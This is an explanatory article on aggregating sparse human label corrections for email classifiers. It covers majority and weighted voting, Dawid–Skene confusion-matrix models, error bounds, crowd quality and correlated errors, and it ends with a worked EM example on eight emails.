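# Aggregating human feedback when each item is reviewed by only a few users

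## What sparse feedback is and how it is described

Many companies sort their incoming email with a classifier, a program trained on examples to give each message one label from a fixed list, such as "finance", "HR" or "IT". Classifiers make mistakes, so the staff who receive the messages can replace a wrong label with the one they think is right. The company wants to combine these corrections into a single best label for each message, a step researchers call aggregation, so that it can measure the classifier and train the next version. Aggregation would be fairly easy if everyone checked every message, but in practice each message reaches only a handful of people. Feedback is sparse when that handful is small compared with the number of people who could have checked the message.

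Two papers from J.P. Morgan's AI research group address this situation directly. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa et al., 2019) describes a support team with a shared mailbox, where a classifier tags each request (as "Tech Failure" or "Wrong Mailbox", say) and one team member handles it. *SURF* (Lockhart, Assefa et al., 2020) studies the case where several people can correct the same message. Most of the theory comes from crowdsourcing, in which an organiser pays large numbers of people online to label images or text.

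### Items, reviewers and votes

An item is one thing to label: an email, an image, a chatbot's answer. A reviewer is a person who may give feedback on items, and the pool is everyone the organiser could ask. Four numbers describe the arrangement:

- N, the number of items;
- K, the number of reviewers in the pool;
- M, the number of reviewers who see each item;
- r, the number of items each reviewer sees.

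When every reviewer labels the same number of items, N × M = K × r, because both sides equal the total number of labels. *Crowd Labeling* (Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini, 2013) represents the data as a table with a row for each item and a column for each reviewer. When feedback is sparse, most of the table is blank.

Notation varies between sources. *SURF* uses N, K and M as above. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) uses ℓ for the number of reviewers per item and r for the number of items per reviewer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, uses M for the number of annotators and K for the number of possible labels, so its formulas need translating before use.

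The simplest aggregation rule is majority vote, which takes the label that most reviewers gave and counts everyone equally. If five people look at an email and three choose "finance", one "HR" and one "IT", the estimate is "finance". Majority vote also needs rules for ties and for the model's label. *SURF* counts the model's label as one more vote, so five reviewers give six votes. When each item has only one reviewer (M = 1), there are no reviewer votes to combine. This was the case in the 2019 paper, where Lockhart and colleagues instead kept a score of how often each person agreed with the classifier.

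### What a reviewer's mistakes look like

Majority vote treats all reviewers as equally reliable. Doing better requires describing how each reviewer errs relative to the true label, which is the correct answer for an item. The usual models assume that this label exists and that nobody has observed it.

A confusion matrix gives, for each true label, the probability of each label the reviewer may choose. Here is an invented one for somebody in accounts:

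| True label | Chooses "finance" | Chooses "HR" | Chooses "IT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| HR | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| IT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

This person is good at recognising finance and IT messages but mistakes three in ten HR messages for finance, perhaps because payroll questions look like accounting. Each row adds up to 1. (Ibrahim and colleagues put the true label in the columns, so their matrices are transposed.) For a yes-or-no question, two numbers determine the whole matrix. A reviewer who catches 80% of fraudulent payments and clears 95% of honest ones has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

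The simulated reviewers in the 2019 paper are extreme cases. A reliable reviewer always gives the true label, so the matrix has ones down the diagonal. A noisy reviewer picks labels at random, so every entry is equal. A confused reviewer follows a fixed but mistaken rule, such as labelling everything from a medical newsgroup as computer graphics in one experiment. A confused reviewer's labels are still informative for aggregation, since an organiser who knew the rule could allow for it, while random labels carry no information.

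Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, put such error rates to work on patient records, where the true response was not available. Their model is still the standard starting point, and it makes three assumptions:

1. Every item has one true label.
2. Each reviewer has one confusion matrix, which applies to every item. The person in accounts mistakes an HR message for finance with probability 0.30 whether the message is a plain holiday request or a cryptic line about deductions.
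3. Once the true label is given, reviewers err independently of one another.

Under the third assumption, probabilities multiply. If an email really is about finance, and one reviewer says so with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, both say so with probability 0.72. In general, for an item with true label t,

P(labels y₁, …, y_M | t) = π₁(t, y₁) × π₂(t, y₂) × … × π_M(t, y_M),

where πⱼ(t, y) is the entry in reviewer j's matrix for true label t and chosen label y.

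Independence here means that when one reviewer mislabels an item, another is no more likely to mislabel it too. Their labels still tend to match, because each usually matches the truth. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question will agree on 82% of items, and both will be wrong on only 1%. If an IT message has the subject line "Invoice" and this fools every reviewer, the assumption fails, and their unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

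The full matrix takes a lot of data to estimate, because it has six free numbers per reviewer with three labels and ninety with ten. A common simplification gives each reviewer one accuracy p and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong labels, so with three labels and p = 0.8, each wrong label has probability 0.1. This needs far less data, but it can't represent the person in accounts, whose errors nearly all run in one direction.

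### Three ways for feedback to be sparse

The word "sparse" can refer to three different shortages, and a system can suffer from one without the others.

Few reviewers per item (small M) is the shortage one notices first. It limits the evidence on any particular email.

Having few items per reviewer (small r) limits what anyone can learn about a particular reviewer. Suppose 1,000 emails get five reviewers each, for 5,000 labels in all. In a pool of 15 reviewers, each person reviews about 333 emails, which is a fair amount of evidence about that person's six error rates. In a pool of 5,000, each person reviews only one email, which is too little to estimate those rates. M is 5 in both cases, and majority vote works the same way.

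Reviewers can be compared only to a limited extent when they have few items in common. When true labels are missing, the evidence about a reviewer comes from how they agree and disagree with others on the same items, and later methods use this evidence. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) represents this overlap as a graph in which each worker is a point and a line joins two workers who labelled at least one task in common. According to the paper, a worker in practice often shares tasks with only a limited set of the others.

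In the email example, the five reviewers on each email form ten pairs, so 1,000 emails produce 10,000 pairings. A pool of 15 reviewers contains 105 possible pairs, and if the organiser assigns reviewers at random, any two of them share about 95 emails. A pool of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, of which at most 10,000 share an email. If each of the 5,000 reviews exactly one email, the graph splits into 1,000 separate groups of five.

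A large r doesn't guarantee that every pair of reviewers overlaps, though. Suppose the pool of 15 is split into three teams of five, and each team reviews a third of the emails. Everyone still reviews about 333 emails, and the average pair still shares about 95, but teammates share all 333 and reviewers on different teams share none. N, K, M and r are the same as under random assignment, but the graph is now in three disconnected pieces. A report that gives only those four numbers leaves out this important difference.

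Real collections vary just as widely. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) lists 19 datasets, three of which appear below beside the invented examples. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) introduced the collection in the last row, NetEaseCrowd, which comes from a commercial platform. Its pool size is calculated from the other three figures.

| Data | Items (N) | Pool (K) | Reviewers per item (M) | Items per reviewer (r) |
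|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, small pool | 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 333 |
| Emails, large pool | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| "fact" (claims about public figures) | 42,624 | 57 | 5.04 | 3,771 |
| "CF" (sentiment of tweets) | 300 | 461 | 5.73 | 3.73 |
| "bird" (is there a duck in the picture?) | 108 | 39 | 39 | 108 |
| NetEaseCrowd | 999,799 | about 2,400 | 6.0 | 2,493 |

"Fact" and "CF" have nearly the same M, but a typical reviewer in "fact" labelled about a thousand times as many items as one in "CF". "Bird" is not sparse, since all 39 people labelled all 108 pictures. A dataset can be sparse and still have five or more labels per item, which Li and colleagues call highly redundant. Redundancy in their sense depends only on the number of labels per item, whereas sparseness depends on M relative to K, and five reviewers are a small part of a pool of 57 and a tiny part of a pool of 2,400.

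### Who gets to see an item

The same M can also arise in different ways. The *SURF* simulation uses 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a pool of 15 simulated users. For each image, it draws 5, 10 or all 15 users, each equally likely to be picked. With random draws like these, the users who see an item are a fair sample of the pool.

A company may forward every email labeled "finance" to the accounts team. Lockhart and colleagues give this routing as their reason for studying small M, but their simulation uses random reviewers instead. Under routing, the classifier's label determines who reviews it, so an HR message that the classifier has mistaken for finance goes to five accountants and to nobody in HR. Good results with five random reviewers therefore don't show how well five reviewers from one team would do, and the effects of routing need separate treatment.

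Other arrangements fall in between. Some crowdsourcing sites let the organiser specify who labels what. Muhammadi and colleagues explain that on many marketplaces, workers choose their own tasks. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) gives the example of online ratings such as Yelp's, where customers' choice of businesses is far from random.

### Correcting a label and giving one from scratch

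In ordinary crowdsourcing a reviewer sees an item and supplies a label. In the email system the reviewer sees an item that already has a label and decides whether to change it. Lockhart and colleagues distinguish feedback "in response to" a classifier from labels that people give *ex nihilo*, out of nothing, and point out that somebody who agrees with a label will usually do nothing. (Somebody who never opened the email also does nothing, a problem of its own.)

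Even people who do check a suggestion are influenced by it. In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Requiring people to supply the right value whenever they flagged an error, rather than only flag it, made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This is called undercorrection, while overcorrection means changing a suggestion that was right. Bonus payments had no consistent effect. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The task had definite right answers, so differences in taste can't explain these results.

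*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a more interpretive task, tagging themes in quotations from community conversations. Five people reviewed each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Reviewers who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of tags differed significantly from that of reviewers who saw none. The model then scored better against the labels it had influenced. A company that measures its classifier against corrected labels should expect somewhat inflated scores for the same reason.

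This affects whether the Dawid–Skene model's third assumption holds. Seeing the same wrong suggestion can lead five reviewers to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be. Beck and colleagues similarly point out that in studies that judge quality by reviewer agreement, a shared suggestion can raise agreement without raising accuracy.

### What the estimate is trying to hit

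So far the target has been the true label, which suits questions of fact. For example, the correct answer to whether a photograph contains a duck doesn't depend on who is looking.

Sometimes the organiser instead wants the full-panel label, which is the label that would result if the whole pool reviewed the item. Suppose 9 of 15 support staff would call a message a complaint and 6 would call it a query. By majority vote, the full-panel label is "complaint", and that may be all the organiser needs if the purpose is to follow the team's own practice. Asking all 15 people settles the full-panel label by definition, but it may not settle a question of fact, because all 15 may share a misconception. A study that scores a method against the full-panel label therefore measures how well a few reviewers stand in for many, not whether they are right.

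For subjective questions, one label per item may be the wrong thing to look for. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, contrast the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, which is true whoever reads it, with the remark "You're being ridiculous." One reader may find the remark offensive every time and another never, and neither has made a slip. In their notation the label that reviewer i is aiming at on item j is

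μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

a shared reading of the item plus that person's stable departure from it. Error is whatever then separates the label a person gives from the label that person meant. If the departures δ are all close to zero, a consensus label is a sensible target. If they are large, a majority vote erases them.

In a dataset that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, the apparent source of error depended on how error was defined. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs of sentences. Two months later, they reviewed the labels and the reasons behind them, including their own. When error meant departing from the consensus, it varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When error meant giving a label that the same annotator later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 between items and 1.19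 between annotators. Both analyses used the same labels, though four people are too few to say much about annotators in general.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the same data can contain both mistakes and real differences of view, so disagreement alone isn't enough to tell them apart. *Position* (2026), which treats every ground truth as something people construct, accepts that inattention causes some disagreement but argues that not all of it is error. One alternative to a single answer is a soft label, which records proportions, such as 60% complaint and 40% query. Another is to keep every reviewer's label separate. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) recommends these for subjects such as hate speech, where a model trained on aggregated labels may reproduce only the majority's view.

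Sparse feedback also makes the alternatives harder to use. With five reviewers, the share who call a message a complaint can only be a multiple of 20%, and with one reviewer it is always 0% or 100%, however divided the reviewer pool is.

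## How accurate a label from a few reviewers can be

Five votes are a poor guide to how divided a pool is, but they may still be enough to pick the right label. How often they do so is easiest to work out if the organiser knows how accurate every reviewer is, so assume that for now. (In practice the organiser has to estimate reviewers' accuracy, which brings errors of its own.)

### Majority vote among independent reviewers

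Take a yes-or-no question and M reviewers, each right with probability p, who err independently of one another. If M is odd there are no ties, and the majority is right when more than half the reviewers are. The number of right votes follows a binomial distribution, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (M + 1)/2 to M,

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of M. For p = 0.7 and M = 3, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, which makes 0.784 in total. Other values follow in the same way:

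| Accuracy of each reviewer | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.787 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.996 |

At p = 0.7, the second and third reviewers together add 8.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the eighth through fifteenth together add only 7.6. Even values of M are inefficient for majority vote. If a coin toss settles ties, two reviewers are right 70% of the time, the same as one, and four are right no more often than three.

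*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces the study of such votes back to Condorcet in 1785. His result also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p, each voter's chance of being right, is below one half. At p = 0.4, going from one reviewer to five lowers the accuracy from 0.400 to 0.317.

With more than two labels, majority vote can improve with less accurate reviewers, because the wrong votes may split. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) showed that with L labels and evenly spread errors, majority vote improves towards certainty as reviewers are added, as long as their average accuracy exceeds 1/L. For example, reviewers who are right half the time would be guessing on a two-label question, but with three labels, the majority vote of one, three and five such reviewers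 is correct with probability 0.500, 0.563 and 0.617 (again with random tie-breaking).

### The luck of the draw

In the binomial formula, each vote is an independent random event. Suppose instead that each person's answer to a given email is fixed, and only the choice of reviewers is random. For example, in a pool of 15 people, 9 would label the email correctly and 6 would not.

If 9 of 15 reviewers are right about an item, one picked at random is right with probability 9/15 = 0.600. The 15 reviewers can form 455 different groups of three, of which 84 contain three right answers and 216 contain two, so the majority is right with probability 300/455 = 0.659. With groups of five, 2,142 of the 3,003 possible groups have a right majority, a probability of 0.713. The majority of all 15 is certain to be right, whereas the majority of 15 independent reviewers, each right with probability 0.6, would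 be wrong on 21% of items.

The result depends heavily on how the pool splits:

| Right answers in a pool of 15 | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.573 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.713 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.919 | 0.978 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.933 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A label from a few reviewers is less reliable when opinion on the item is closely divided. If 15 people split 14 to 1, any three of them include at most one dissenter, so the majority label is the same whichever three are chosen. If they split 9 to 6, a group of five typically votes three to two, and replacing one reviewer can reverse the label. An organiser who has a batch that everyone reviewed can measure this effect by repeatedly drawing small groups of reviewers and counting how often the label changes.

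If 9 of the 15 reviewers hold the wrong answer, the majority of a random five gives the true label with probability 0.287, and the majority of all 15 is always wrong. Even so, a small group's label can match the true label about as often as it matches the full-panel label. In a pool of 15 independent reviewers who are each right with probability 0.7, the majority of a random five matches the true label on about 84% of items and the full-panel label on about 85%.

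*Learning to Predict the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) aims to estimate the full panel's label, a task it calls "approximating the crowd". Its method, CrowdSense, adds reviewers until the estimate of the crowd's majority is certain enough. CrowdSense treats reviewers as statistically independent, an assumption better suited to large crowds. The assumption can't be quite right in a small pool, because each vote is also part of the majority being estimated.

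### Giving better reviewers more weight

Majority vote ignores anything the organiser knows about which reviewers are more accurate. If three independent reviewers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.792, which is worse than the best reviewer alone. Adding two more independent reviewers with accuracy 0.6 lowers this further, to 0.786.

The remedy follows from multiplying probabilities, as the Dawid–Skene model allows. Suppose the two labels, A and B, are equally common. A vote for A from a reviewer with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is true as if B is true. A vote for B changes the odds by the same factor in the other direction. Multiplying these factors over all the reviewers gives the odds that A is the true label, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which reviewer j has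 the weight

wⱼ = log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)),

known as the log-odds of being right. Berend and Kontorovich credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). No other rule has a lower probability of error under these assumptions.

With natural logarithms, used from here on, a reviewer with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with accuracy 0.6 gets 0.41. The two weaker reviewers have a combined weight of 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the best reviewer and is right with probability 0.9. Six reviewers with accuracy 0.6 would all have to disagree with the best reviewer to outvote them. A reviewer who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so each of their votes counts towards the opposite label.

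The rule extends to cases where one label is more common than the other or reviewers make one kind of error more often. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) gives a version for reviewers with any sensitivity and specificity, adding a term for how common each label is. In the earlier fraud example, reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If 5% of a company's payments are fraudulent, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are 1 to 19 before anyone reviews it. A vote for "fraud" multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, so after one such vote the probability of fraud is only 46%. A second raises it to 93%.

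*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) proves that when all reviewers have the same error rate, below one half, on both labels, plain majority vote matches the best possible rule on every item exactly when each label's share of the items exceeds that error rate. The condition doesn't depend on M, the number of reviewers per item, because the narrowest possible majority is one vote. With an error rate of 0.3, a one-vote lead multiplies the odds in favor of the leading label by 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. If 80% of messages are queries and 20% are complaints, the initial odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "query" outweigh that lead, so a message with two votes for "complaint" and one for "query" is still more likely to be a query.

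In a simulation with that split and three reviewers per item, majority vote scored 0.786 and the best rule scored 0.841. On a real dataset with balanced labels and 20 reviewers per item, Purificato and colleagues found that both scored 0.942.

### Bounds on the error of a weighted vote

A weighted vote has no short formula like the binomial one, because every combination of votes has its own total weight. Berend and Kontorovich instead bound its error by means of a single number, the committee potential:

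Φ = Σ (pⱼ − ½) × log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)),

with one term for each reviewer of the item. A guesser contributes 0, a reviewer with accuracy 0.7 contributes 0.17, and one with accuracy 0.9 contributes 0.88. For independent reviewers and equally common labels, the error of the best weighted vote satisfies

3 / (4 × [1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]) ≤ P(error) ≤ exp(−Φ/2).

The error is thus small if and only if Φ is large. An organiser can reach a large Φ with many mediocre reviewers or a few excellent ones. (Ma and colleagues print the same inequalities with a Φ twice this size, which makes the upper bound too strong for large committees.)

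For a handful of reviewers, these bounds are very loose. Five reviewers with accuracy 0.7 have Φ = 0.85, which places the error between 0.003 and 0.65, while the binomial formula gives 0.163. Kontorovich and Avital give tighter bounds. With equally common labels and symmetric errors, their upper bound, which they credit to earlier work, is half the product of 2√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) over the reviewers. They also improve the lower bound. For the same five reviewers, the range narrows to between 0.13 and 0.32. With so few reviewers, though, it is easy to calculate the exact error by listing all 32 combinations of votes.

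The bounds are more useful for seeing how fast the error rate falls as M, the number of reviewers per item, grows. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, found that reaching an error rate of ε takes about (1/I) × log(1/ε) reviewers per item when the organiser knows each reviewer's accuracy, p. I is the average of −log(2√(p(1 − p))) over reviewers. If every reviewer has accuracy 0.7, I is 0.087, and when an item already has many reviewers, cutting the error rate tenfold takes roughly 26 more.

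As reviewers are added, error falls more slowly under majority vote than under the weighted vote, unless all reviewers are equally accurate. For a large crowd in which one third of reviewers have an accuracy of 0.9 and two thirds have 0.6, the formulas of Gao and colleagues imply that majority vote needs about 1.9 times as many reviewers as the weighted vote to reach the same low error.

### Crowd quality and the number of reviews needed

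An organiser planning a project often knows something about the pool as a whole but not who will turn up for a given item. What matters then is an average over the pool. When p is close to one half, log(p/(1 − p)) is approximately 2(2p − 1), so a reviewer's term in Φ is approximately (2p − 1)². The average of this square over the pool is the crowd quality:

q = average of (2p − 1)².

Crowd quality, q, is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.04 to the total, one who is right 70% of the time contributes 0.16, and one who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.64, as much as sixteen reviewers at 60%. In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 28 workers compared colours. Their q was about 0.175, the same as if each of them had been right 71% of the time.

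Karger, Oh and Shah, who ran that experiment, proved in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that the reviews needed per item for an error rate of ε grow in proportion to

(1/q) × log(1/ε).

The paper's method achieves the target with (32/q) × log(2/ε) reviews per item when there are many items and each reviewer sees at least 1 + 1/q of them, which is enough for the method to learn who is reliable. When q is at most 2/3, for some crowds no method can reach the target with fewer than (1/(2q)) × log(1/(2ε)) reviews per item.

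The lower bound comes from an extreme crowd, in which a share q of the reviewers are perfect and the rest guess. All M reviewers of an item are guessers with probability (1 − q)ᴹ, and the organiser can then do no better than toss a coin, even knowing which reviewers are perfect. The error is therefore at least ½(1 − q)ᴹ with any aggregation method. At q = 0.16, this is 0.209 for five reviewers and 0.037 for fifteen. Five equally good reviewers with the same q have an error of 0.163, so q alone doesn't determine the error rate. The lower bound is for the worst crowd with a given q, and particular crowds may be easier.

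These formulas are also too loose for choosing M. For q = 0.16 and a 5% error rate, the lower bound is about 7 reviews per item and the sufficient number is about 740, but 15 equally accurate reviewers would be enough. The formulas are better for comparisons. Halving the crowd quality doubles the reviews needed. Reducing the target error from 5% to 0.5% requires only about 1.6 times as many, according to the formula for the sufficient number.

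Majority vote can need many more reviews, on the order of 1/q² in the worst case. In the crowd of perfect reviewers and guessers, the perfect reviewers give the right label an average lead of qM votes, while the guessers' votes produce a random lead of around √M in either direction. The perfect reviewers' lead is larger only when M exceeds 1/q², which is about 33 reviewers at q = 0.175, compared with about 6 for 1/q. If all reviewers are equally accurate and q is the same, the average lead is √q × M, so majority vote also needs only on the order of 1/q reviews.

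Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, likewise found that a few experts among many guessers are the hardest case when the crowd is weak. They constructed an example in which the Dawid–Skene estimator converges to the truth exponentially fast while majority vote never converges to it. But they found majority vote more robust when the model of how reviewers behave is wrong, so it is worth keeping as a check.

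### What the requirement assumes

The result of Karger, Oh and Shah assumes that reviewers come at random from the pool, that they are right more than half the time on average, that all items are equally hard, and that errors are independent. An organiser needs the second assumption because squaring hides whether reviewers tend to be right or wrong. A crowd that is always wrong has q = 1, the same as a crowd that is always right, and the organiser couldn't otherwise tell them apart.

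In practice, items differ in difficulty, and a few reviewers can easily mislabel an item on which even perfect reviewers would disagree. In *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, Khetan and Oh (2016) assume that a perfect reviewer sees an item as positive with some probability a, and they define the true label as the answer a perfect reviewer would give more often. The item's clarity is λ = (2a − 1)², which is 1 for a clear item and 0 for one that splits perfect reviewers evenly. An ordinary reviewer with accuracy p also sees the item as positive with probability a, but reports that impression correctly only with probability p. If a = 0.6 and p = 0.7, that reviewer gives the true label with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and a majority of five gives it with probability only 0.575.

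In this model, the number of reviews needed grows as 1/(λq) instead of 1/q. An item with a = 0.6 has λ = 0.04 and needs about 25 times as many reviews as a clear one. If every item gets the same number of reviewers, the least clear items determine that number.

Independence matters most. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption in their analysis, since an organiser can easily estimate how common each label is. Suppose that on 80% of emails each reviewer is right with probability 0.8, but that the other 20% have misleading subject lines and each reviewer is right with probability only 0.3. Everyone still has an overall accuracy of 0.7, and within each kind of email the errors are independent. The majority is nevertheless much less accurate than the binomial formula gives for p = 0.7:

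| | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Shared misleading emails | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.807 |

As the number of reviewers grows, accuracy approaches 0.80, because the majority becomes almost always right on the ordinary emails and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a common cause pushes individual accuracy below one half. If the common cause lowers accuracy but never below one half, the majority vote still converges to the truth, but more slowly. Reviewers on the same team may well share such causes.

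A common way to express the loss is an effective number of votes. If every pair of reviewers' errors has correlation γ, M reviewers are worth about

M / (1 + (M − 1)γ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/γ. In the email example γ is 0.19, so fifteen reviewers are worth about four and no number of them is worth more than 5.25. The formula matches how much the share of right votes varies, which isn't the same as matching the accuracy of the majority. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that the ceiling applies to equally correlated judges and is not a general bound.

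*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows how much correlated errors can reduce the value of adding judges, though its judges were AI models. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

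## Learning each reviewer's reliability from shared items

A weighted vote requires each reviewer's accuracy, which an organiser without true labels can't measure directly. The organiser can, however, see how often reviewers agree on the items they share. On a yes-or-no question, two independent reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement rate is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

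2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

With three reviewers, the agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, whereas a single pair gives one equation for two. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of their shared items, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1, where p is Ann's accuracy. Ann's accuracy is therefore 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Cal. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so the organiser has to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong on average.

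In real data, there may be ten labels instead of two, reviewers may make one kind of error more often than another, and the agreement rates come from a limited number of items. The usual approach is to look for the error rates that would make the observed labels most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimates.

### The Dawid–Skene procedure

Dawid and Skene found these estimates with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models in which some quantities are unobserved. If the organiser knew the true labels, counting would give each reviewer's confusion matrix. If the organiser knew the matrices, multiplying probabilities would give the likely true labels. EM starts from a rough guess at the labels and alternates between these two calculations:

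1. Label every item by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true. Count how often each reviewer gave each answer for each true label, and how common each label is.
3. Use these confusion matrices and label frequencies to calculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the majority labels, until they hardly change.

In symbols, let Tᵢ(t) be the current probability that item i has true label t, and let ρ(t) be the frequency of that label. Step 2 sets ρ(t) to the average of Tᵢ(t) over all items, and sets reviewer j's confusion matrix to

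πⱼ(t, y) = (sum of Tᵢ(t) over items that j labelled y) / (sum of Tᵢ(t) over all items that j saw).

Step 3 multiplies the label's frequency by the matrix entries for the answers that the item received,

Tᵢ(t) ∝ ρ(t) × π₁(t, y₁) × … × π_M(t, y_M),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) prints the same formulas for annotators who all label everything, so the lower sum there runs over all items. With sparse feedback, it must leave out the items the reviewer never saw. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents a ready-made implementation.

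### One round on eight emails

Suppose four people sort emails into complaints (C) and queries (Q), and three of them review each email. The last column shows the result of the round worked out below.

| Email | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Majority | Probability of "complaint" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | – | C | 0.92 |
| 2 | C | C | – | C | C | 0.95 |
| 3 | Q | – | C | Q | Q | 0.25 |
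| 4 | – | Q | C | Q | Q | 0.14 |
| 5 | Q | Q | C | – | Q | 0.11 |
| 6 | Q | Q | – | C | Q | 0.16 |
| 7 | Q | – | C | C | C | 0.43 |
| 8 | – | C | C | Q | C | 0.73 |

Majority vote labels four emails as complaints and four as queries, so each label has a frequency of 0.5. Each reviewer saw three emails of each kind. Ann, for instance, answered "complaint" for two of the three majority-labelled complaints she saw and for none of the three majority-labelled queries.

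Taken literally, the counts would make Ben right every time, on the evidence of six emails. A common precaution is to add one imaginary answer of each kind to every row, so that 2 out of 3 becomes 3 out of 5:

| Reviewer | Answers "complaint" to complaints | Answers "complaint" to queries | Effect of voting C on the odds of "complaint" | Effect of voting Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.2 | × 3 | × 0.5 |
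| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| Cal | 0.8 | 0.8 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Dee | 0.6 | 0.4 | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |

Cal labels everything a complaint, so Cal's vote doesn't change the odds. This affects email 7, where Cal and Dee outvoted Ann. The odds of "complaint" start at 1. Ann's vote multiplies them by 0.5, Cal's by 1 and Dee's by 1.5. The final odds are 0.75, a probability of 0.43, so the estimated label changes to "query". In a second round, which uses the estimated probabilities instead of the majority labels, the probability of "complaint" falls to 0.33.

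Without the imaginary answers, some estimates would be exactly 0 or 1. Gao and Zhou warn that an estimate that reaches either value stays there in every later round, even if it is poor. They prevent this by keeping each accuracy between a small number λ and 1 − λ.

Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the starting point matters. Gao and Zhou devised a starting point from which the error rate falls about as fast as any method can achieve, even if EM runs for only one round. Their proof requires every reviewer to label every item and the number of items to exceed the square of the number of reviewers, so it doesn't cover sparse feedback.

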